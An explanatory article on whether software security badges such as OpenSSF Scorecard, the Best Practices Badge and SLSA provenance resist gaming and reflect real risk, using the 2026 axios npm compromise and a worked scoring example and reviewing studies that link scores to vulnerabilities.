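# Can security badges for software projects resist gaming and show real risk?

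## What is a security badge, and what does it promise?

A security badge is any public mark, score or certificate that gives people information about the security of a software project or package. Many badges are small coloured images near the top of a project's web page. Others are numbers in a public database, or signed files that a computer checks. Trockman, Zhou and colleagues studied the images in *Adding Sparkle to Social Coding* and treated them as signals that the people who run a project use to point to qualities outsiders cannot easily see. Most security badges concern open-source software, which anyone may read, copy and reuse, and whose users rarely know the people who wrote it. Several come from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation.

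### Installing a library

Suppose a developer is building a shop's website, and the page has to fetch current prices from a server. Other people have already written good code for sending web requests, so she looks for a library, which is ready-made code that her program can call. In JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, a common choice is axios. She runs the command shown on its npm page, `npm install axios`, and a few seconds later the library is on her machine.

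That one line depends on the work of quite a few people. The source code of axios is in a repository, an online folder that keeps every version of every file and records who changed what. This repository is on GitHub, the largest site for hosting them. The maintainers decide which changes go in and when a new version comes out. For each release, they or their automated build system bundles the code into a package and uploads it to a package registry, a public site from which others download it. npm, the main registry for JavaScript, lets anyone publish. The install command fetches the package from the registry without checking it against the repository. Users mostly assume that the package matches the repository's code.

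Installing a package also installs its dependencies, the other packages it needs in order to work. Axios's dependencies have dependencies of their own, and npm fetches them all. *Small World with High Risks* (2019), which studied npm as it stood in 2018, found that a developer who installs an average package is trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. In *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*, Tafani-Dereeper (2026) counted 174,000 npm packages that depend on axios, which has more than 100 million downloads a week and is probably run by many people who have never heard of it.

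Almost nobody reads all that code before installing it. A badge is supposed to be the quick substitute.

### Accidents and attacks

A badge might cover either accidental flaws in the code or code that an attacker planted. Axios had both problems in early 2026.

The accident became public on 9 February. According to *CVE-2026-25639 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the part of axios that merges configuration settings crashed whenever it was given a setting with one particular name. An attacker who could get a program to accept such a setting could crash the program. This is a vulnerability, an unintended flaw in code that an attacker could use. The maintainers fixed it in version 1.13.5 and, for the older line of versions they still maintain, in 0.30.3.

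The attack came seven weeks later. Solar Designer (2026), in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack [v1.14.1] [0.30.4]*, passed on the lead maintainer's account of it to a security mailing list. Someone posing as the founder of a real company had invited him to a chat workspace with the company's branding and what he later took to be fake staff profiles, and then to a video meeting. During the meeting he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the update, which gave the attacker control of the machine and his npm login. On 31 March the attacker used his npm account to publish versions 1.14.1 and 0.30.4, which stayed on npm for about three hours. Both were malicious packages, meaning they contained code intended to harm whoever installed them. Tafani-Dereeper compared 1.14.1 with the genuine version before it and found identical source code. The only meaningful change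 was an extra dependency that axios never used and that installed a remote-control program on the victim's computer.

So a badge that rates the code in the repository would have looked the same on the morning of 31 March as it had the night before. Updating promptly protected people against the February flaw, but on 31 March the people who updated promptly were harmed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recommended in *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (2026) that npm be set to ignore any version less than seven days old. A single mark for "security" has to obscure this conflict between updating promptly and waiting.

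### How a flaw becomes a CVE

The February flaw is CVE-2026-25639. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities, and each entry in it is also called a CVE. The catalogue dates from 1999, according to NVD. The MITRE Corporation maintains it, with sponsorship from the US Department of Homeland Security and CISA.

An entry starts when someone finds a flaw and reports it to a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation allowed to assign CVE numbers. This is often the software's supplier, but it can also be an open-source foundation, a research group or a vulnerability database. OSV's *CVE-2026-25639* (2026) lists GitHub as the authority for the axios flaw and gives a severity of 7.5 out of 10. The authority closest to the product gets the first chance to decide whether to assign a number. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA)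 Operational Rules* (2026), if the flaw is already public and that authority declines or does not respond for 72 hours, a supervising body must judge the matter and, if the flaw is real, find someone else to assign the number. The assigning authority then writes a record that identifies at least one product and the type of flaw, and must publish it within 72 hours of disclosing the number. An authority can also reject a report, and a supplier who disagrees with an entry can have it marked as disputed.

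In practice, the process is slower than the rules suggest. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) summarises a closed meeting with staff of six US government agencies, one of whom complained that numbering authorities were taking several months to declare CVEs. NVD staff, who add severity ratings and lists of affected products to the entries, now concentrate on flaws that attackers are known to have exploited and flaws in software that the federal government uses or classes as critical.

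A CVE exists only where somebody looked, found something and reported it, so a project with no CVEs may be sound or merely unexamined. The catalogue is also built around accidental flaws. The CVE Program's rules forbid authorities to count general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability, and let them decide whether a legitimate product that someone has tampered with gets a CVE number. Research that judges badges by counting CVEs therefore measures accidental flaws and mostly misses malicious code that someone planted.

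### Who vouches for what

Badges differ most in who is doing the vouching.

| Badge | Who vouches | For what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenSSF Best Practices Badge | The project | Its own working habits |
| OpenSSF Scorecard | An automated tool | Practices visible in the repository |
| Provenance | The build system | Where a package came from |
| Product label or certificate | An outside body | A product that it has assessed |

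To earn the Best Practices Badge for a project, a maintainer logs in to the badge website and fills in a form. Once the maintainer enters the repository's address, the site examines the repository and answers what it can, and the maintainer marks the remaining criteria as met, unmet or not applicable. According to Better Scientific Software's *OpenSSF Best Practices Badge Program*, the basic "passing" level has 43 things a project must do, 10 it should do and 14 suggestions, with more at silver and gold. A newer and shorter series, called Baseline, has only mandatory security requirements and draws partly on government regulations. One requires anyone who wants to change sensitive parts of the repository to log in with more than a password. GitHub already enforces this, so the site marks it as met for every project there.

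Wheeler (2026) writes in *Getting an OpenSSF Baseline Badge with the Best Practices Badge System* that "badge claims are mostly self-assertions." Automation can overrule some false answers, and the answers are public, so anyone can challenge them. In *Criteria Discussion*, OpenSSF defends self-assertion because there are millions of open-source projects and nobody could pay outsiders to inspect each one. It accepts some risk of false claims, which it thinks is small, and acknowledges that no set of practices can guarantee software without vulnerabilities. Earning the badge does take some work, since only about a tenth of the projects pursuing it hold the passing level at any one time.

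Anyone can run Scorecard on a public project without the project's permission, and the tool doesn't rely on the project's own claims about its security. According to *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026), OpenSSF introduced it in November 2020 so that people would not have to assess repositories by hand. It runs 18 automated checks on a repository, such as whether someone reviews changes before they are merged, and combines the results into a score from 0 to 10. OpenSSF scans a million of the most heavily used projects every week and publishes the results, and maintainers can choose to display their score as a badge.

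Scorecard's home page promises more near the top than it does further down. OpenSSF first gives one purpose of the tool as "to help open source consumers judge whether their dependencies are safe". It later describes the checks as heuristics that produce both false alarms and misses, and warns that the combined score does not show which practices a project follows. The later description is the accurate one because, as *Assumptions to Evidence* (2025) notes, Scorecard covers the practices that a program can measure automatically on GitHub. It would detect little of a careful review that two maintainers conduct by email.

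An attestation is a signed statement about a piece of software that others can verify. Provenance is the attestation that records where a package was built, from what source and by what process. A framework called SLSA (pronounced "salsa") grades how far users can trust that record. In SLSA's own analogy, a list of ingredients is useful only if the factory was clean and the seal on the jar is intact. The axios attack shows why such a record is useful. Tafani-Dereeper found in npm's public data that the last genuine version had come from the project's automated build system, while the malicious one had come straight from the maintainer's personal account. Anyone who checked for that change could have spotted it before installing. SLSA does not cover whether the developers wrote the code carefully or meant well.

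For a label or certificate, someone outside the project assesses it, such as a government agency or a testing laboratory. For example, a laboratory might examine a home router before its maker is allowed to print a mark on the box. This assessment costs money, so such marks are far more common on commercial products than on free libraries that one or two people maintain in their spare time.

### Who relies on badges

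Security badges are most obviously aimed at developers choosing a library. *Trusting code in the wild* (2024) cites a series of studies in which developers used visible signals, including contributors' reputation, to pick their dependencies. It is less clear how much such signals change what developers actually do. In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen and Sood (2026) bought GitHub stars, the site's equivalent of a "like", for a random set of new Python packages and found no discernible effect on downloads. Stars measure popularity and are not security badges, and new packages are hard to promote by any means, but the result is still a reason for caution about the claim that a mark on a project's page affects what people install.

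Companies can write badges into rules, where they may have more force than on a web page. A buyer can make a SLSA level a condition of a contract. A firm can also run Scorecard to enforce its own policy, such as refusing any library with an archived repository. Funders can use OpenSSF's weekly Scorecard scan to compare a million projects when they decide which ones need help.

Governments go further and demand statements from suppliers. Hamer and colleagues describe how a 2021 executive order in the United States required companies that sell software to the federal government to attest that they develop it securely. From 2023, companies did so on a standard form signed by a chief executive. A 2025 order called for machine-readable attestations instead, but a later order withdrew that demand, and the signed form was still in force at the time of the July 2025 meeting. Officials at the meeting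 were not impressed with the form, pointing out that a clean kitchen can still produce dangerous food. Industry participants at earlier meetings had made a similar complaint about another federal requirement, lists of software components, saying that it had become a checkmark and that companies supplied the minimum.

### Gaming, and two tests for a badge

Gaming means raising a score or earning a badge without lowering the risk that the badge stands for. It need not involve a lie. A project can add a file explaining how to report a vulnerability and then never open the mailbox. The file is real, a tool finds it, and users are no safer. (When Wheeler writes that OpenSSF has "intentionally gamified" its badge, he means the progress bar that fills up as a maintainer completes the form, which is there to encourage honest work.)

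Two tests help to judge any badge. The first is whether projects with the badge, or with a higher score, go on to have fewer serious vulnerabilities, fix them faster, or ship fewer malicious releases than comparable projects without the badge or with a lower score. Answering this requires data, and the answer can differ between accidental flaws and deliberate attacks.

The second test is how hard the badge is to fake. It comes from signalling theory, which began in economics and biology. *A Lot of Talk and a Badge* (2023), a study of the personal badges that GitHub awards to its users, distinguishes assessment signals, which only someone with the quality can produce, from conventional signals, which are linked to the quality only by custom. Lifting a heavy weight is an assessment signal of strength, while wearing a gym T-shirt would be a conventional one. Ticking "met" on a questionnaire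 is closer to a conventional signal. A build system's signature is closer to an assessment signal, since a forger would have to break into the build system or trick it.

Resisting gaming and showing real risk are separate tests, and a badge can pass one and fail the other. Provenance is hard to forge but doesn't show whether the code has accidental flaws, while an easily faked questionnaire might track outcomes fairly well as long as nobody has a reason to cheat. Whether a badge deters faking also depends on how the effort compares with what the faker stands to gain. The person who took over axios spent about two weeks on it and mocked up a whole company, so a badge that takes an afternoon to fake would not have slowed them down. It might deter someone who publishes hundreds of malicious packages and would have to spend an afternoon on each.

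## How does a repository become a score out of ten?

Scorecard needs only a repository's address to produce a score, and no person reviews the project. It reads the project's files, recent history and whatever GitHub settings it can access, runs 18 checks on them, and averages the results into an aggregate score.

The checks use some GitHub terms. A commit is a saved batch of changes. A pull request is a proposal to add commits to the project, which other people can comment on and approve before the commits are added. The main branch is the official line of development, separate from side branches where people try things out. A workflow is a script that GitHub runs automatically, for example to test every change or to build and publish a release.

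### The 18 checks

Each check gives a whole number from 0 to 10, or -1 if Scorecard cannot find enough evidence to decide. The repository's score is an average of the checks, weighted by the risk level OpenSSF gives each one: 10 for critical, 7.5 for high, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low. The level depends on how easily someone could exploit the weakness, according to OpenSSF's *Build better security habits, one test at a time*.

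The last column of the table shows the results for an invented project, a small JavaScript library. Its only maintainer works on it every week, occasionally merges a stranger's pull request, and uploads new versions to npm from her own laptop.

| Check | Weight | What earns points | Example library |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous-Workflow | 10 | Workflows that never run strangers' code or text with the project's privileges | -1 |
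| Binary-Artifacts | 7.5 | No compiled programs stored among the source files | 10 |
| Branch-Protection | 7.5 | GitHub settings that restrict changes to the main branch | 0 |
| Code-Review | 7.5 | A second person's approval on recent changes | 0 |
| Dependency-Update-Tool | 7.5 | A tool that proposes updates to dependencies | 0 |
| Maintained | 7.5 | Activity in the last 90 days | 10 |
| Signed-Releases | 7.5 | Signature files next to recent GitHub releases | -1 |
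| Token-Permissions | 7.5 | Workflows that have read-only access unless a step needs more | -1 |
| Vulnerabilities | 7.5 | No known, unfixed vulnerabilities | 10 |
| Fuzzing | 5 | A tool that feeds the program random input to provoke crashes | 0 |
| Packaging | 5 | A workflow that publishes the package | -1 |
| Pinned-Dependencies | 5 | Build tools fixed to one exact copy | -1 |
| SAST | 5 | A tool that scans the source code for typical flaws | 0 |
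| Security-Policy | 5 | A file explaining how to report a vulnerability | 0 |
| CI-Tests | 2.5 | Automatic tests on pull requests | 0 |
| CII-Best-Practices | 2.5 | The Best Practices Badge | 0 |
| Contributors | 2.5 | Recent authors from several companies | 0 |
| License | 2.5 | A licence file | 10 |

Some checks measure less than their names suggest. According to OpenSSF's documentation, Signed-Releases looks for files with endings such as `.sig` but does not verify the signatures. Dependency-Update-Tool can detect that a project has enabled an update tool, but not whether anyone merges the updates. The Contributors check relies on the "company" field that GitHub users fill in themselves.

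### Working out the average

To get the aggregate score, Scorecard multiplies each check's score by its weight, adds up the results, and divides by the sum of the weights. It leaves checks scored -1 out of both sums.

The 18 weights add up to 105. In the example, the five inconclusive checks have a combined weight of 35, which leaves 70. Binary-Artifacts, Maintained, Vulnerabilities and License each score 10 and have a combined weight of 25, so they contribute 250 points. The other nine checks contribute nothing. The library's aggregate score is 250/70, or 3.6.

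All of these results follow from the documentation. The library has no workflows, so Scorecard has nothing to examine for Dangerous-Workflow or Token-Permissions. Pinned-Dependencies covers both workflows and build scripts, and the library has no build scripts either. Scorecard also has nothing to examine for Packaging or Signed-Releases, because the maintainer publishes to npm from a laptop and never creates a release on GitHub. Most of the nine zeros are for things she hasn't got round to or can't do alone. She gets a zero for CI-Tests because she merged some pull requests without running tests on them. This is a bit perverse, since the check would be inconclusive and her score would be 3.7 if she had never accepted a pull request.

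The arithmetic matches a score of 5.4 that OpenSSF (2026) published in April for a repository named setec. Only Signed-Releases was inconclusive, so the remaining weights add up to 97.5. Nine checks scored 10 and contributed 525 points in total, and 525/97.5 rounds to 5.4. Setec earned these points for measures such as an update tool, a code scanner, a security policy and workflows without dangerous patterns. But the repository was less than 90 days old, nobody had approved any of the 27 recent changes that Scorecard examined, and the main branch had no protection.

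The score depends heavily on how Scorecard treats missing evidence. If it counted each -1 as a 0, the example library would drop from 3.6 to 2.4. Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, report that Scorecard once gave a 10 on Dangerous-Workflow, Token-Permissions and Pinned-Dependencies to projects that had no workflows or dependency data to examine. Under that rule, the library would score 5.1. OpenSSF's weekly scan also changes the score, because it skips CI-Tests, Contributors and Dependency-Update-Tool, which would take too many requests to GitHub. Without those three checks, the library scores 4.3. So a maintainer who runs the full tool and a user who looks the project up in the public database can see different scores on the same day.

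### Five checks in detail

For Code-Review, Scorecard checks roughly the last 30 commits for an approval on GitHub. It also accepts approvals in two other review systems, Prow and Gerrit, and changes that one person wrote and another merged. Reviews by bots, including AI, don't count, because OpenSSF wants a second person to understand the code. Scorecard's documentation describes a stepped scale that deducts 7 points for one unreviewed change by a human, all 10 for two or more, and 3 for unreviewed changes by bots. Newer versions may have moved to a proportional scale, since setec's result gives a fraction ("0/27 approved changesets") that Scorecard then converts to a score. A maintainer who commits everything herself gets 0 on either scale. OpenSSF accepts that full review is infeasible for one-person projects and advises them to recruit more maintainers.

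Code-Review concerns what people did, whereas Branch-Protection concerns what GitHub would let them do. The points come in five tiers, and a project has to complete one tier before it can earn anything from the next:

- 3 points for stopping anyone from deleting the main branch or overwriting its history
- 6 for requiring at least one reviewer before a merge
- 8 for requiring an automatic test to pass
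- 9 for requiring two reviewers, plus approval from whoever is responsible for that part of the code
- 10 for cancelling old approvals when new commits arrive, and for applying the rules to administrators too

Scorecard can read some of these settings only if an administrator runs it. When an outsider runs it, it scores the project as if it met all the requirements that only an administrator can check. An outsider may therefore get a higher score for a project than its owner does.

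The Maintained check comes closest to following a formula. According to *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard*, Scorecard adds the commits from the last 90 days to the maintainers' activity on issues (the bug reports and requests that people file on GitHub). It divides the total by the number of weeks, about 12.9, and multiplies by 10, with a maximum score of 10. Six events in 90 days give a 5 and thirteen give a 10. Thirteen commits in one afternoon score the same as one a week. Archived projects and projects less than 90 days old get 0, although -1 would be the obvious result for the new ones because OpenSSF describes them as too new to assess. Leaving the check out would have raised setec's score from 5.4 to 5.8. OpenSSF also points out that some software is simply finished, such as a library that determines whether a number is even.

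For Vulnerabilities, Scorecard looks up the project and its dependencies in OSV, a public database of known vulnerabilities. According to Zahan and Williams, a score of 10 means no open vulnerabilities, 9 means one, and 0 means more than nine. A project that nobody has ever examined gets a 10. Severity does not affect the score. A single open vulnerability would lower the example library's aggregate score from 3.6 to 3.5, while deleting the licence file would lower it to 3.2. The library would therefore lose more for a missing licence than for three unfixed vulnerabilities, even though License has a third of the weight. Most projects with problems have either a few or a great many. The median repository in the npm study had one open vulnerability, the average was 16.4 and the worst had 637, which gets the same 0 as a project with ten.

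Scorecard's Security-Policy check mostly matches text, so a two-sentence file can earn all ten points. The check looks for a file named `SECURITY.md` and gives 6 points if it contains an email or web address, 3 more if it contains any other text, and the last point if it has at least two matches for word stems like "vuln" and "disclos" or for numbers that suggest a deadline.

### What real projects score

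Zahan and Williams obtained OpenSSF Scorecard scores for 146,951 repositories behind npm packages that at least one other package depends on. None reached 10, and the highest-scoring group ranged from 7.3 to 9.1. On individual checks, 85.9% of the repositories scored 0 on Branch-Protection, 86.7% on Maintained and 74.6% on Code-Review.

Yet only 25 repositories had an aggregate score of 0. A project gets credit for having no compiled programs or known vulnerabilities, and most projects also have a licence. If the maintainer of the example library stopped working on it and nothing else changed, its Maintained score would fall to 0 within three months and its aggregate score would settle at 2.5. A project therefore scores about 2 or 3 just for existing with nothing visibly wrong.

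In the npm study, Signed-Releases returned -1 (inconclusive) for 97.7% of the repositories and Packaging for 97.4%, because npm authors mostly release their software through the registry, not GitHub. These two checks cover the path from repository to user, where the attacker struck in the axios case. So for nearly every npm package, the score does not assess the step at which someone could swap the package for a malicious one.

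Kalu, Thiruvathukal and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security*, ran Scorecard on 5,937 repositories of research software, meaning programs written for or used in scientific work. The median score was 2.9, compared with 3.9 for 2,575 repositories of the Apache Software Foundation, which looks after many well-established open-source projects. Missing evidence doesn't explain the gap, since the median share of inconclusive checks was lower for the research software (22%) than for Apache (28%, or five checks out of 18, as in the example library). The kind of maintainer seems to matter more. Research software maintained by one person had a median score of 2.7, against 3.6 for research software run by a community or foundation.

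The score is misleading if read like a school mark, because 3.9 looks like a failure but is typical of Apache. Half of Apache's repositories scored between 3.3 and 5.1, so setec, a few weeks old and with no code review, would have ranked in the top quarter. A company that refused every library below 5 would have accepted setec and rejected most of Apache's repositories. These distributions don't show whether a 5 is safer than a 3, because they contain no data on what happened to the projects afterwards.

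### The questionnaire

The Best Practices Badge is one of the 18 checks, under its old name, CII-Best-Practices. OpenSSF gives 10 points for a gold badge, 7 for silver, 5 for passing and 2 for having started. Because the check has the lowest weight, a gold badge adds only 25 of the 1,050 weighted points that a perfect project would collect.

On the badge's own website, OpenSSF uses the words MUST, SHOULD and SUGGESTED to show how strict each question is. To earn a badge, a project has to meet every MUST and MUST NOT, and meet each SHOULD or give a good reason for not doing so. For a SUGGESTED item, the maintainer only has to answer, even if the answer is "unmet". The gold badge also requires more than one developer, which rules out the example library however carefully its maintainer works.

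OpenSSF presents self-certification as a way to make up for a weakness of Scorecard, which can report only what it detects. A person filling in the form can describe a practice that no program would recognise and give reasons for it. For example, maintainers who test their code on a private server can say so on the form, although Scorecard may give the project a 0 on CI-Tests. However, the form takes maintainers time to fill in, and readers have to trust the answers. In principle, the form and Scorecard could be used to check each other, but Scorecard only includes the badge level in its average and does not compare the answers with its own findings.

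The site's newer series is the Open Source Project Security (OSPS) Baseline. *Open Source Project Security Baseline*, an early draft, sorts its criteria by category and by how mature a project should be before it has to meet them. The first two criteria, both at the lowest level, were the rule about multi-factor authentication (logging in with more than a password) and giving each collaborator the fewest permissions possible. The Baseline now has three levels and 59 requirements, called controls. A project either meets a control or doesn't, and results aren't averaged, so meeting one control can't make up for failing another.

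Scorecard and the Baseline treat multi-factor authentication differently. OpenSSF strongly recommends it to all maintainers but has no Scorecard check for it, because the hosting sites GitHub and GitLab don't reveal which accounts use it. The Baseline requires it, and every project on GitHub passes that requirement automatically.

Some projects now combine these systems. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2026) reports that Kubescape, an open-source project with more than a dozen repositories, completed six badges in OpenSSF's Security Slam programme by using Baseline controls and automated checks across its repositories.

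### From one number to separate findings

OpenSSF says in Scorecard's documentation that the tool isn't meant to be "a definitive report or requirement that all projects should follow". It describes every step of the scoring as opinionated, including which checks to run and how much each one counts. It also warns that scores change whenever the developers add or refine a check, so a project's score can fall even if the project hasn't changed.

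It also warns that there are many ways to arrive at the same score. Suppose a second library differs from the example in four equally weighted checks. Its maintainers reviewed every change and have the strictest branch protection, but they store compiled programs in the repository and stopped work last year. It scores 10 on the two checks where the first library scores 0, and 0 on the two where the first scores 10, so it also gets a 3.6. A user worried about abandoned dependencies should avoid the second library, but has no such reason to avoid the first.

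Schrock and Kaul, two Scorecard maintainers at Google, attribute the problem to the scoring. They call scoring subjective and the underlying data objective, and they describe publishing the data as the remedy. Version 5 did this as "structured results". OpenSSF's *Releases* explains that it breaks the checks into individual heuristics, known as probes, from which users can choose. One probe reports only whether a repository is archived. Project maintainers can also attach a note to a result they think is wrong or incomplete.

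*Scorecard v6* (2026), by project maintainer justaugustus, proposes turning Scorecard into an "evidence engine" that would keep the old scores and add a PASS, FAIL or UNKNOWN result for each Baseline control. The project adopted the plan in March 2026. The UNKNOWN label would be an improvement for projects like the example library, where five checks are left out of the average and a user who sees only "3.6" can't tell that they are missing.

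According to the plan, Scorecard's probes at the time fully covered 8 of the Baseline's 59 controls and partly covered 17. They did not cover another 31, and a tool like Scorecard cannot observe the remaining 3. The list of practices that OpenSSF considers basic is therefore much longer than the list behind the Scorecard number, and checking some of them will always depend on what maintainers report.

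### What Scorecard cannot see

Scorecard works best on projects that do everything on GitHub. Its weekly scan covers only GitHub projects. The tool also runs on GitLab, but the Dangerous-Workflow, Token-Permissions and SAST checks don't work there, and OpenSSF is still validating many of the others. A project that runs its own server with different software gets no score. Even on npm, whose users mostly favour GitHub, Zahan and Williams had to drop 877,312 of 2.1 million packages (41%) because they could not link them to a GitHub repository. A missing score is easy to mistake for a bad one, especially if someone fills the empty cells in a spreadsheet with zeros.

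Scorecard can give a misleading result when it runs on a copy of a project whose code review happens elsewhere. The developers of PostgreSQL, one of the most widely used databases, post their patches to a mailing list and argue about them there, sometimes for months. PostgreSQL's GitHub repository is a mirror, a copy for people's convenience. It contains the finished commits and none of the discussion, so a project with an unusually demanding review process could get a 0 on Code-Review. Much of the older software that other programs depend on is developed in similar ways, because its developers settled on them long before GitHub opened in 2008.

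Several checks also detect the use of a GitHub feature and treat it as a security property. Branch-Protection reads GitHub's settings, so a project that controls access to its code another way gets no credit. Packaging recognises only publication through GitHub's workflows. CI-Tests searches for the names of a few well-known testing services, or the word "test". OpenSSF states in its documentation for Packaging and CI-Tests that a low score is not a definitive sign of risk, but the badge shows only a number, without this caveat.

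## Do projects with higher scores have fewer vulnerabilities?

Nobody has shown convincingly that projects with higher scores have fewer vulnerabilities. At least four studies have compared Scorecard results with records of known vulnerabilities, and they disagree. A 2022 study found more reported vulnerabilities in packages with higher scores. A much larger 2025 study of npm found fewer, but its score seems to have included the same vulnerabilities it was supposed to predict. A September 2026 study of 66 projects used in farming found no connection. The fourth study, by the company Sonatype, identified the checks that best separate projects with known vulnerabilities from those without, but did not test whether higher scores go with fewer vulnerabilities.

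Security advice that sounds sensible can turn out to be wrong, so the question needs data. *Evaluation of Security Practices Towards the Enhancement of Software Supply Chain Security* (Zahan, 2025) gives the example of password rules. For years organisations required capital letters, numbers and symbols, but studies later found that people responded by reusing passwords and making small, predictable changes to them.

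### Higher scores, more reports

In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022) expected packages with higher scores to have fewer vulnerabilities. In September 2022 they collected vulnerability records from OSV and the security company Snyk's similar database. Their sample had 1,833 npm packages with a total of 3,655 vulnerabilities, and 589 packages with a total of 2,261 vulnerabilities from PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. They then looked up the Scorecard results for all 2,422 packages.

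The researchers first tried to predict the number of vulnerabilities in a package from its results on individual checks. They judged the predictions by R-squared, the share of the differences in vulnerability counts between packages that a model accounts for. R-squared is 100% for a model that gets every count right and 0% for one that always guesses the average. Three of their four models reached between 9% and 12%, and the fourth did slightly worse than guessing the average.

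They then tried the aggregate score on its own. Contrary to what they had expected, each extra point went with 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities. A package scoring 6 would have 1.5 more than a package scoring 3, which is a lot when the average package had about two. The link was statistically significant but weak, with an R-squared of 4%.

The researchers suspected that popularity explained this. The packages averaged 72 million downloads and 427 direct dependents. Popular packages attract more people looking for vulnerabilities, and probably have more people to review code. The researchers did not adjust for popularity, so they could not separate its effect from the score's.

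Two features of the dataset also limit what it can show. Every package in it had at least one reported vulnerability, because the researchers started from the vulnerability databases. They could test whether high-scoring packages had fewer reports, but not whether those packages were more likely to have none. The vulnerability records also covered each package's whole history, while Scorecard mostly describes recent activity. A project that introduced code review because of a serious vulnerability in 2018 would appear in the data as a high scorer with a bad record.

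Zahan and colleagues nevertheless named Maintained, Code-Review, Branch-Protection and Security-Policy as the most important checks, and wrote that adopting these practices would improve security. This doesn't follow from their results. The ranking shows how much the models relied on each check to predict the number of reports, and a check can rank high because projects that do well on it have more reports.

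The same objection applies to models published in October 2022 by Sonatype, which sells tools for managing open-source components. The models sorted 12,786 Java projects into those with known vulnerabilities and those without. According to Zahan and colleagues, the checks that mattered most were Code-Review, Binary-Artifacts, Pinned-Dependencies and Branch-Protection. But if popular projects tend to have both code review and reported vulnerabilities, a model could use code review to predict reported vulnerabilities quite accurately without giving any reason to think that code review helps.

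### Two versions of the npm study

The 2025 study of npm cited in the last section instead counted the known, unfixed vulnerabilities in each package and in all its direct and indirect dependencies. Only about 0.1% of npm packages have a reported vulnerability of their own, which is too few to build a model on. Including dependencies provided plenty of data, but the resulting count depends heavily on which dependencies a project chooses and whether it keeps them up to date, and much less on how well its maintainers write code.

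They also measured two delays. Mean time to remediate (MTTR) is the average time a package keeps using a vulnerable version of a dependency after a fixed version is released. Mean time to update (MTTU) is the same measure for any outdated dependency, vulnerable or not. If a dependency releases a security fix on 1 March and a package switches to it on 1 June, those 92 days count towards both. MTTR averaged nearly three years and MTTU averaged 21 months. MTTR was available for only 15% of the packages, since it requires a vulnerability in a direct dependency and a released fix.

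A low MTTU isn't always good, because updating promptly can do harm, as it did for people who updated axios on 31 March. The measures can also conflict. In Zahan's data, packages with more open vulnerabilities tended to have a slightly shorter MTTR.

The study's results changed a great deal between versions. An early version covered 146,951 repositories, and the revised version, which is also a chapter of Zahan's thesis, covers 145,817. The table shows the results of both. A coefficient describes how the outcome changes when the score rises by one point. A matched difference is the gap between high-scoring projects and similar low-scoring ones. Negative values are good results for Scorecard.

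| Outcome | Coefficient, early version | Matched difference, early version | Coefficient, revised version | Matched difference, revised version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open vulnerabilities | -1.4 | -1.9 | -0.20 | -5.2 |
| MTTR | -0.1 | +74.7 days | -0.05 | -216.8 days |
| MTTU | -0.2 | -0.5 | +0.03 | -52.3 days |

The revised figures are the ones to use, but the MTTR row calls for caution because the result reversed between versions. In the early version, high-scoring projects took 75 days longer than similar projects to replace vulnerable dependencies. In the revised version, they were 217 days faster. The projects were nearly the same in both, so the reversal must come mostly from changes in the analysis. The early version split the projects at the median score, while the revised one compared the top quarter with the rest. The revised version also calculated the difference in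 another way and added the time since a project's last commit to the characteristics used for matching.

Zahan reports a 95% confidence interval of 193 to 242 days faster for the MTTR result. This interval accounts for chance variation in which projects were sampled, but not for the choice of method, which evidently mattered more.

The study's matched results compare projects that scored above 3 with projects that scored below 3. The median npm repository in the study scored 2.0, and the top quarter began at 3. The example library from the last section scored 3.6 with no code review, branch protection or security policy, so it would have counted as a high scorer. The results don't show whether a project that scores 8 is safer than one that scores 5, which a user reading the badge would probably want to know.

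### What a coefficient of -1.4 means

The early version mistakenly interpreted its coefficient of -1.4 as 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities for each extra point on the score. The model used a log link, so it predicts the logarithm of the expected number of vulnerabilities. Adding to a logarithm multiplies the original number, so each extra point multiplies the expected count by e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the coefficient.

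For -1.4 the result is 0.25, so each extra point would cut the expected number of vulnerabilities by about 75%. A project with 10 expected vulnerabilities would have 2.5 after gaining one point and 0.6 after gaining two. These estimates apply only to part of the model, because it deals separately with some of the many projects that have no vulnerabilities.

An effect that large is hard to believe, because a project can gain a point on Scorecard by making a few small changes, and these are very unlikely to remove three quarters of its vulnerabilities. In the revised analysis, this type of model did not produce a stable answer, so Zahan replaced it with a simpler one. The new coefficient of -0.20 means about 18% fewer vulnerabilities per point, which would take the same project from 10 to 8.2. Among the matched projects alone, the coefficient is -0.26, or about 23% fewer vulnerabilities per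 point.

The early matched difference of -1.9 is also hard to interpret. While preparing the data, the researchers converted the vulnerability counts and MTTU to logarithms, but not MTTR, and their description doesn't make clear which form they used for matching. If they used the logarithms, that might explain why the difference was -0.5 for MTTU but +74.7 for MTTR. Half a day would be a very small effect on MTTU, which averages 634 days.

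### The score contains part of the outcome

Zahan took the number of open vulnerabilities mainly from Scorecard's own Vulnerabilities check, which deducts a point for each one. The outcome is therefore part of the score.

The thesis avoids this problem in one place. When analysing individual checks, Zahan left out Vulnerabilities because it was the source of the outcome. For the analysis of the aggregate score, however, the thesis describes the tool's own weighted average, which includes the check, and its account of the method doesn't mention recalculating the average without it. (The 2022 study had less to worry about, because none of its packages had an open vulnerability when the researchers collected the scores.)

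The example library's score of 3.6 includes a 10 on the Vulnerabilities check. If six known vulnerabilities turned up in its dependencies and nothing else about the project changed, its result on that check would fall from 10 to 4, and its aggregate score would fall from 3.6 to 2.9. The vulnerabilities alone would move the library from the high-scoring group to the low-scoring group, and a researcher who then compared the groups would find more vulnerabilities in the low-scoring one.

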